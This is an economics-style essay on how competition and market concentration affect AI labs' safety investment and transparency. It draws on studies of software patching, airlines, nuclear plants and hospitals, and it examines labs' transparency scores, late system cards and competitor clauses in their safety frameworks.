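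A monopolist that sells several versions of a product has another reason to hold quality down. In Mussa and Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality*, the monopolist makes its cheaper versions worse than competing sellers would, so that customers who can afford the best version aren't tempted to save money. A lab could likewise offer weaker data protection or lower reliability in its cheaper versions. It would have less reason to do this with safeguards against weapon-building, which do little good if the cheapest version lacks them.

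Market power can also make a seller more cautious. *Sell First Fix Later* models a software company that can release a product early and repair it afterward. It finds that a monopolist releases the product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. This finding depends on the value of early access and the low cost of repairs. Delay looks much better if a flaw could cause a disaster before anyone fixes it.

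### Who gains from a better safeguard

A new safeguard is an innovation, and economists have long disagreed about whether monopolists innovate more. Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that large firms with market power drive much of technical progress, since they can pay for research and expect to profit from it. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from an innovation than a newcomer does. Suppose a safer design would let its owner earn $100 million a year. A newcomer would gain the full amount, but a monopolist that already earns $70 million would gain only $30 million, because the new product would replace its old one.

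Arrow's comparison changes if the newcomer might get the design first. The monopolist could then lose some or all of the $70 million it already has, so the threat of entry can make it invest.

Philippe Aghion and four colleagues tried to reconcile the two views in 2005. In their theory, firms that are level with each other innovate to escape competition, and they innovate more as competition grows. Strong competition gives a firm that has fallen behind less reason to innovate, because catching up would bring it little profit. The first effect dominates when competition is weak and the second when it is strong, so innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. They found this inverted U in British companies' patents.

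No one knows where the AI market lies on such a curve. The theory also concerns improvements that customers will pay for. A lab trying to get ahead of a close rival may prefer a more capable model to a safer one, as the race models assume, and patents on faster chips would count as innovation as much as patents on safeguards.

### One provider and its competing customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models spending on AI safety directly. In it, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The language model lowers the firms' costs but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving a customer bad legal advice. Any resulting fines or loss of reputation fall entirely on the firm that used the model, not on the provider.

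The provider moves first by choosing how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm can add safety training of its own before deciding how much to produce. The provider's training helps every firm, while a firm's own training suits its business better but helps nobody else. In a simple case, a firm's accident costs per unit of output are

*b*/(*k* + √*n*)

where *k* is the number of training examples the firm uses, *n* is the number the provider uses and *b* measures how costly accidents are. The square root means that 100 of the provider's examples are worth 10 of the firm's own.

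Competing firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. Fewer accidents mean lower costs, so a firm with a safer chatbot expands and takes business from its rivals. Suppose the firms' products score 0.8 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. With two firms, for each dollar one gains from lower accident costs, the other loses 40 cents. With five firms, the four rivals together lose 73 cents. (The figures for this model are calculated from Tsoy's formulas.) A firm ignores its rivals' losses, but a cartel would count them and invest less, which is one reason carmakers might agree to hold back emissions technology.

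The provider has the opposite problem. It earns money from safety only because a safer model lets it charge higher fees, and bargaining gives it only part of what the extra safety is worth to the firms. Together, the firms would gladly pay it to do more, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has already invested. If the provider has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, it uses a quarter of the examples that would maximize the industry's profit. Charging by the amount of text processed weakens its incentive further.

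This underinvestment is only a tendency. When the provider does all the safety training, the fees it can charge depend partly on how much each firm wants to take business from the others. If enough of its customers compete closely, the provider may then invest more than the industry's profit would justify.

The table shows how the training behind each firm's product changes with the number of firms. It assumes subscriptions, equal bargaining power and provider examples that cost a twentieth as much as a firm's own. All quantities are in units of the firm's own examples, and the market size is arbitrary.

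| Competing firms | Provider's training | Each firm's own training | Total behind each product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| 5 | 25 | 27 | 52 |
| 10 | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| 20 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 50 | 46 | 0 | 46 |

When there are few firms, they do most of the training themselves, and the total falls as competition reduces their profits and leaves each with fewer sales to protect. Once there are many firms, the provider does all the training. Its training serves every customer at once, so each additional customer gives it a reason to do a little more. In this example the increase is small, and products never again become as safe as they were with two firms.

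### Minimum standards and liability in Tsoy's model

A legal minimum on the provider's training may only shift training from the firms to the provider, without making the products safer. With two firms, the provider in the table uses 100 examples, worth 10. If a regulator required 400, worth 20, each firm would cut its own training from 55 to 45, and the product would be as safe as before. The industry's profit would rise because the provider can do the training once, and more cheaply, instead of each firm doing it separately. Only a requirement worth more than 65 would make the products safer.

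A minimum for the finished product also has no effect below 65. Above 65, the firms have to meet it, and the provider invests at least as much as before. Neither kind of minimum lowers total investment in the model, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to do without AI.

Dividing the same accident costs differently between the provider and the firms changes only the fee, since the provider passes its share on to the firms. But making the provider pay for additional harm raises investment if training can prevent most of that harm, and can lower investment if the harm is mostly unavoidable, because AI then becomes less profitable for everyone.

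Tsoy's results cover everyday errors that become rarer with more training data, but not catastrophic risks. The model also assumes that AI doesn't let one customer drive the others out of business. Its measure of market welfare leaves out consumers' losses from accidents, although an extension adds them.

The model has only one provider, which is a larger limitation for studying market power among labs. The firms counted in the table are that provider's customers. Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers and concludes that competition among them would lower fees and leave safety investment unchanged, provided that customers found it costly to switch. If so, concentration among labs wouldn't affect safety spending. But the sketch matches providers with customers before anyone invests, perhaps at random, so a lab can't win customers by making its AI safer. This leaves out the main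 reason to expect competition to increase safety spending.

### How fast rivals fix security flaws

Software companies often find the same security flaw in their products, for instance because they use the same code. Each then has to write a patch, and the time it takes is a fair measure of its effort. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, used differences in the number of companies that shared a flaw to estimate the effect of competition. Companies responded both to rivals in their own market and to companies in other markets that had the same flaw.

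An earlier version of the paper, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), found that competition from sellers of similar products brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, because customers could compare the companies and punish the slow ones. The risk that another affected company would patch first, and so reveal the flaw to attackers, brought it forward by about 24 days.

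Larger sellers also released patches sooner. Companies with 10 percent higher sales released patches about two and a half days earlier on average, which makes sense because a patch costs roughly the same to write however many customers need it. At that rate, doubling a company's sales would bring its patches forward by about 18 days. A merger between the only two sellers of a product might still make patches slower overall, because the gain from size would offset only about a third of the delay from losing a competitor. This is a rough calculation from average effects, and the study didn't look at mergers.

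The 24-day effect also shows that disclosure can change how much companies spend on safety. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that publishing a flaw made the software's vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Frontier labs are in a similar position when an outsider publishes a way around a model's safeguards, if a fix exists.

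Web browsers are a counterexample. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, studied 586 browser flaws that companies discovered and patched between 2007 and 2016, and found that patches came faster when the market was more concentrated. The benefit was smaller for dominant companies, which patched more slowly than less dominant ones with the same number of competitors.

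Browsers are free, so their makers compete on quality and earn money from advertising and search traffic. In Jo's theoretical model, a fixed number of users divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to how secure each one is, and the cost of security rises with the square of its level. With *n* equal companies and no loyal users, each chooses a level of security proportional to

√(*n* − 1)/*n*

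A monopolist chooses a security level of zero because security wins it no new users. Security is highest with two companies. With five, each product is 20 percent less secure than with two, and with ten it is 40 percent less secure, because each company has a smaller share of users to gain or defend. Loyal users weaken the incentive further, so dominance can undo the benefit of concentration.

With more companies, combined spending on security rises but each product becomes less secure. Two companies together spend a quarter of the industry's revenue on security and five spend 40 percent, yet every user gets a less secure browser when there are five, because each company pays separately for its own protection. If frontier AI worked the same way, the industry's total safety budget could rise while each model became less safe.

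### Airline profits and accidents

Concentration might raise spending on safety by raising profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the link between profits and safety with data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, so the cost of the accidents couldn't have lowered that margin. Rose also controlled for flight length, experience, foreign routes and conditions in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high.

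Rose found that airlines with operating margins 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The effect was larger when Rose compared the same airline in good and bad years, so differences in management between airlines don't fully explain it. It was still modest, roughly equal to one year of the general decline in accident rates, which fell by about 7 percent a year over the period.

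The link was strongest among smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect. The difference was sharper in data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, where one extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines but more at large ones. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may watch them more closely. By analogy, extra profit would improve safety most at a lab short of money, and might do little at one that already dominated the market.

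A later study covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, the American university where its author worked, it found that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. One possible reason is that managers just short of a profit target are the most tempted to cut back on safety. If so, a lab about to miss a revenue forecast might be a greater worry than one with steady losses.

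Neither study measured competition. Rose warns that the results don't count for or against airline deregulation, because judging it would require knowing how it affected profits and whether airlines had previously spent too much or too little on safety. In another paper, Rose describes economists' argument that regulation had suppressed price competition and led airlines to compete on service instead. If airlines had also competed on safety, freeing prices could have lowered safety even at airlines that remained profitable.

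### Nuclear plants after deregulation

For decades, regulated utilities ran America's nuclear plants and charged prices based on their costs. Beginning in the late 1990s, they sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't, and found that safety improved after the sales. Hausman's summary for the London School of Economics (2014) lists fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

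Hausman's explanation is that a nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner paid the market price loses a lot of money whenever the plant stops. Utilities that could recover their costs from customers had less to lose from a shutdown. This mechanism can work even if customers don't care about safety, but it requires a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and Hausman doubts that the result would hold under looser rules. An owner about to close a plant for good might also skip repairs.

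The finding is less secure than it first appeared. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected several problems in the data and methods of this line of research and found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns. Without data from 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. There is still fairly good evidence that exposure to market prices didn't make the plants obviously less safe, but weaker evidence that it made them safer.

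The sales also concentrated ownership. Most owners had previously had only one or two reactors, but the three largest companies came to control over a third of the country's nuclear capacity. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* associates deregulation and consolidation with a 10 percent increase in operating efficiency, mostly from fewer and shorter outages. Large owners may have spread good practices among their reactors, and competition may have pushed them to keep the reactors running, but these results don't separate the two effects. Owning many reactors also isn't the same as having market power, since the plants still competed with coal and gas.

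As with frontier AI, the worst nuclear accident would mostly harm outsiders and could cost more than the plant's owner could pay. Hausman notes that the data can't measure the risk of such a catastrophe directly. Unplanned shutdowns also cost the owner money, so one would expect the profit motive to work best at preventing them. A lab similarly has good reason to prevent failures that take its service offline, but we can infer little from that about how much it would spend to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

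### Hospitals with fixed and negotiated prices

England's National Health Service has tried hospital competition under two sets of rules. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts and negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought care for patients. Those buyers could see prices and waiting times much more easily than death rates. Carol Propper and colleagues found that hospitals facing more competition had shorter waits but more deaths among patients admitted with heart attacks.

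From 2006, patients could choose their hospital for planned treatment, and the government set the price, so hospitals couldn't compete on price. Zack Cooper and colleagues, and separately Martin Gaynor and colleagues, found that heart-attack deaths then fell more where hospitals faced more competition. Researchers like to use heart-attack deaths because ambulances usually take the patient to a nearby hospital, so a hospital can't as easily improve its figures by attracting healthier patients. Critics replied that competition for planned operations had no obvious way to improve emergency care.

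The difference between the two periods fits a simple calculation. Suppose better care would cost a hospital $1 million and attract 1,000 more patients. If the fixed price leaves $2,000 per patient after costs, the investment earns $2 million. If a price war cuts that margin to $500, the investment earns only $500,000, which is less than it cost. The hospital would then do better to spend the money on lower prices, especially if buyers can see a price cut but not better care.

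### What buyers can see and what they pay

These studies suggest that competition raises spending on safety when buyers want safety, can see it and can't get a lower price instead. The English hospitals after 2006 are the clearest example. A fixed price isn't enough. New York's emissions garages also had fixed prices, but more competition there made tests more lenient because drivers wanted to pass.

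Prices don't have to be fixed for companies to respond to rivals. Many companies in the patching study set their own prices and still responded, probably because business customers could easily see who had released a patch. The browsers fit the pattern less well. They were free and their makers competed on quality, yet patches came faster when the market was more concentrated. Jo's theoretical model may explain this. In the model, going from one company to two helps a great deal, but each further rival reduces what any one company can gain.

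Competition probably encourages AI labs to spend on preventing failures that customers notice, such as leaked data or bad advice. Anthropic and OpenAI would each have less reason to do this if it lost its main rival. Catastrophic risks are harder for customers to judge, and prices are falling quickly, so competition may reduce spending on preventing them, as it appears to have reduced the quality of care that patients couldn't easily judge in England's hospitals in the 1990s.

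A monopoly wouldn't necessarily spend more on preventing a catastrophe. It would have the money and no rival to rush it, but the airline evidence suggests that extra profit does little for safety at firms that already have plenty. Nuclear owners stayed careful because they would lose revenue for as long as a regulator kept their plant closed. A dominant lab would face a similar incentive only if someone could stop it from selling an unsafe model.

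### What labs spend

There is too little public data on labs' safety budgets and staff to test any of this. The best-known figure comes from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to a team working on the control of AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. By then it faced stronger rivals but had also been through a fight over its leadership, so the episode can't show the effect of competition.

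Safety budgets would be hard to compare even if every lab published them. Training a model on people's judgments of its answers makes it more useful as well as less harmful, so a lab could count all, some or none of the cost as safety spending. Staff numbers are also hard to compare, because an engineer may split the week between improving a product and securing it. Spending may also rise because models have become more dangerous. If a lab doubled its safety budget while its models became three times as expensive to test, it would be testing each one less thoroughly than before.

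## What frontier labs have published and promised as rivals caught up

Labs keep most details of their safety budgets private, but two independent projects have graded AI companies' openness, one since 2023 and the other since 2024. Over the same years, the labs have rewritten their safety frameworks several times, and some gave competition as a reason.

### Transparency scores from 2023 to 2025

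Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main model, with one point for each item the company has made public. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 questions cover how a company built its model, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles misuse. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or publish more, which raised the average score by about 10 points.

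The averages below come from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research center that runs the index. The latest edition of the index is from December 2025.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Lowest and highest | 12 and 54 | 33 and 85 | 14 and 95 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
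| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry safety body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

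The scores don't follow market concentration in any simple way. Du estimates that the HHI fell throughout this period, while the average score rose by 21 points between the first and second editions and then fell by 17 in the third. The researchers changed how they measured transparency both times, so neither the rise nor the fall is reliable evidence that competition makes companies more or less open.

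In 2024 they began asking companies to write their own reports, and companies used these to publish new information on an average of 16.6 questions. In 2025 the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged and made many of the others stricter. They also added four companies, which averaged just 21.5. The nine companies in both editions went from an average of 55 to 49, a fall of 6 points instead of 17. (This is a calculation from the published scores.)

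Stricter questions probably explain part of that smaller fall too, but some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that submitted a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025.

Even with identical questions every year, three averages couldn't isolate the effect of concentration. Jin could compare health plans in counties with few rivals to plans in counties with many, but the AI labs all sell in much the same market, so in any given year they face the same HHI. Copyright lawsuits also gave companies a new reason to hide their training data, governments passed disclosure laws, and models became more dangerous. Any of these could have changed the scores.

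Most of the questions also have little to do with safety. Only ten of the 2025 questions cover model risks and mitigations. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned seven of those ten points, Google three and xAI none. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing how they built their models. A lab can therefore report its safety tests fairly fully and still get a low total. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing information about their data, and that companies may hide their computing power because they see it as a competitive advantage.

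Companies publish results about their models' capabilities more readily than results about their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues point out that strong capability results help sell a model, while evidence of risk can help someone sue the company that made it.

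Transparency also seems to depend on the type of customer. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers and 23 for the two that sell mainly to consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask questions. This fits the view that informed buyers can make sellers disclose. But the gap was widest for training data and other inputs, and business sellers such as IBM may have fewer valuable secrets to protect. IBM disclosed that its model cost about $10 million to build, far less than frontier labs spend on theirs.

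### The three leading labs share the most about safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) addresses safety transparency more directly. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, three of which appear below.

| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
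|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | B− | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | D− |
| xAI | D | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | D− | F | F |

The three leading labs got better grades for sharing information than for assessing risk. This doesn't necessarily mean they publish more than they find out, because the information-sharing grade covers much besides test results, including whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions, whether it signed the EU code, what it says about proposed laws, and whether it answered the institute's survey. The experts also relied mainly on public evidence, so they often couldn't tell whether a company did little safety work or disclosed little of it.

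Still, the gap between the top three and everyone else is large, and the same three companies collect 95 percent of the spending in Menlo's latest figures. On its face, this supports the idea that dominant labs disclose more. Money alone can't be the reason, since Meta and Alibaba are also rich and got a D+ and a D. The leaders may disclose more because the press and governments watch them more closely, or they may have become leaders partly because business customers trusted them. A comparison of companies at a single date can't separate these possibilities or show what the three would publish with more or fewer rivals.

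Age explains little. Anthropic dates from 2021, only two years before xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, while Meta has had an AI laboratory since 2013.

Legal differences explain which companies have a safety framework better than they explain how good those frameworks are. Five of the nine companies, all American or American-owned, have published one, and the Future of Life Institute links the latest updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. Three of the four companies without one are Chinese. They face mandatory filings and security assessments, which may give them less reason to make voluntary public commitments. But xAI and Anthropic operate under the same California law and got very different grades. Mistral, the only company based in the EU, came last overall.

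A company's culture probably matters, though it is harder to measure. Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, and the company discloses little about them. But a founder's stated beliefs evidently don't guarantee openness. Elon Musk has warned about AI for years, but xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and skipped the survey after taking part in earlier editions.

The grades also fit poorly with the theory that new competitors use disclosure to win trust. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI are the youngest companies in the group and have the three lowest overall scores. They may not expect evidence of safety to win them customers, or they may have little good evidence to show.

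### Late and missing system cards

Neither index says much about timing, which matters because a system card is most useful before people start relying on the model. In 2025, several labs released models first and documented them later:

- OpenAI launched its research agent, deep research, in early February and published the system card about three weeks later.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later.
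- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

Google and OpenAI each gave a reason why its usual practice didn't apply to the model. A lab in a hurry can skip documentation without breaking a promise to document its frontier models if it classifies a release as experimental or not at the frontier. Sixty British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul.

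Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without documenting its safety tests. The case for competition relies on this kind of pressure. It may have helped persuade xAI to publish a model card, but it didn't stop the company from launching Grok 4 without one.

These delays came when several labs had models of similar quality, which fits the argument that labs take fewer precautions when they race. But these are only a handful of cases, and nobody knows how punctual the same labs would have been with fewer rivals.

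Since January 2026, California has required a report with each new frontier model, so a large lab that publishes late risks a fine. A report can still be on time and leave out a lot. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run controlled trials of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. xAI had published nothing on whether its models could automate AI research.

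Some testing also comes late in a way that release dates don't show, because labs use new models internally before they sell them. A dangerous model could do damage during that time. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and it reported that the testing finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff. OpenAI drew criticism for this, while companies that disclosed nothing on the subject gave critics less information to use against them.

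### Promises that depend on rivals

Safety frameworks contain promises to act as well as to publish. For instance, a lab might commit to delaying a model until it has adequate safeguards. Competitor clauses weaken such commitments.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its own requirements if another lab releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other lab's, and share information to back this up.

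The last condition limits how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards, but the limit depends on how careless the rival is. On a scale from 0 to 10, if OpenAI normally required safeguards at 8 and a rival released a similar model at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more careful than the rival, provided it met the other conditions. If a third lab with a similar clause matched the rival's 3, the 8 would become harder to defend. OpenAI's clause does at least require it to tell the public when it relaxes its rules.

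Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 dropped the general commitment in earlier versions not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had adequate safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). A footnote in the October 2024 version had already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer was creating serious risks without equivalent protections.

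The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what every lab does. If one careful lab stopped and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic changed the policy in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledges has not yet arisen.

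The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that any lab with a model that can automate AI research make a strong argument that even state-backed thieves couldn't steal the model and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to do ambitious security research, monitor its internal AI development thoroughly and report regularly on its progress, but it doesn't guarantee that it will meet the recommended standard.

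### More publication in return

In the same rewrite, Anthropic promised to publish more. It has now committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it has released and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Each report must describe the evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it.

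Competition can release Anthropic from a duty to stop, but the company must then publish more. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the report.

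The rewrite also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on. One goal was to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its defenses against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside hackers in its bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic describes such goals as public aims rather than hard commitments, so it can change one it expects to miss. However, it has said it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it.

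It isn't surprising that competition would affect the two kinds of promise differently. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, losing a tenth of one quarter's sales to a delay would cost it $1.7 billion. A long report takes some staff time, and the lab can redact whatever would help its rivals most.

Competition may not fully explain the change. The old policy depended on knowing when a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that was getting harder. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that ruling out that a model had crossed one of the thresholds for automated AI research required more subjective judgment than it would like. A lab with no rivals would have had the same problem. California's new law, under which labs can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, is a less likely cause because Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents.

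### Appendix A, clause by clause

Anthropic kept three commitments to delay in Appendix A of its policy, but they apply only in particular competitive situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed or is expected to, plausibly because of automation.

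| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
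| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it significantly reduces risk and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first commitment is strongest when Anthropic has no rival at the frontier. Once a rival catches up, Anthropic no longer has a duty to delay, even if its model is no safer than before, so the policy follows the same logic as the race model.

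The second commitment covers a close race, but it no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. If each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all of them are careful is 80 percent with one rival, 51 percent with three, and 33 percent with five. OpenAI's clause has the same weakness, because each additional lab might release a dangerous model without safeguards. But labs aren't independent. If they copy each other or obey the same law, the labs in a crowded market might all be careful or all be careless.

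Anthropic must match its rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are careful. A rival that protects its models well but publishes little therefore creates no such obligation, though it might if it published convincing evidence. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment.

The third commitment is a modest version of the "race to the top." It applies regardless of how capable the models are, and one better safeguard at one competitor is enough to trigger it. More competitors would make such a safeguard more likely, but Anthropic would have to learn about it to copy it. The commitment excludes safeguards that would be more expensive for Anthropic than for the lab that invented them.

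None of the three requires Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, the case that worries people most about AI races. Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause in any situation, but this statement doesn't commit it to pausing.

### Critics and defenders

The AI Safety Index's expert panel severely criticized these changes, judging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. One panelist thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." The Future of Life Institute also quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, as saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." The institute wants labs to treat their pledges to pause as binding whatever their competitors do.

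*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, gives a milder assessment. GovAI values the new reports and roadmap but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It would rather labs be honest about their constraints than retain commitments they wouldn't follow. It worries most that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

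The disagreement is partly about whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise under pressure. If so, the public lost a real protection and got some documents instead; otherwise, it lost only a false sense of security. No one can test this directly, because Anthropic changed the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

Anthropic's later behavior gives its defenders some support, since it shows that a lab can act alone without having promised to. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei wrote that AI's risks depend partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)"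 to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

A pause on general release is narrower than the old commitment, which also covered training. Anthropic was the market leader by Menlo's measure, and a leader may find it easier to wait than a lab trying to catch up. The pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it at any time.

### What Anthropic wouldn't let its rivals read

A lab can publish more reports without publishing more evidence. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to internal data so METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the conclusions but leaves out much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most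 informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

This is a direct example of proprietary cost, which until now has mostly been an assumption in economic models. Anthropic let an outsider see the evidence and reach an uncomfortable conclusion, but kept that evidence from competitors. A lab with no close rivals would have had less reason to redact, though it might still have redacted something because faster progress elsewhere could also endanger the public. Anthropic would have removed much of the same material whether it wanted to protect its lead or slow a dangerous race, so the redactions alone don't show which motive mattered more.

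The agreement allowed METR to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But readers can't easily check METR's judgment, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret some of the redacted evidence.

An earlier case is harder to explain by competition. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic's best estimate was a speedup of just under two times, but the company said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would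 have been more informative.

The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of AI progress is one of the tests for Anthropic's automated-research threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Knowing that Anthropic's estimate was uncertain would hardly help a rival build a better model. The public version made a borderline result look further from the threshold than it was, and outsiders learned this because a reviewer had read both versions.

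Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a Risk Report covers highly capable models and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers see almost everything and publish their opinion of the report and its redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require a review of any Risk Report, though Anthropic may keep that review private. To reduce the pressure on reviewers to please a client, Anthropic excludes those whose success depends entirely on continued work for it and similar companies. At least 200 employees can also read the full report, a rule that replaced access for all regular staff in July 2026.

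### Bad news that labs published anyway

Labs sometimes voluntarily publish unflattering results. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed a test without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to show that one set of tests had the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk. It also relaxed some of the rules it had failed to meet, for example by extending the time between tests from three months to six.

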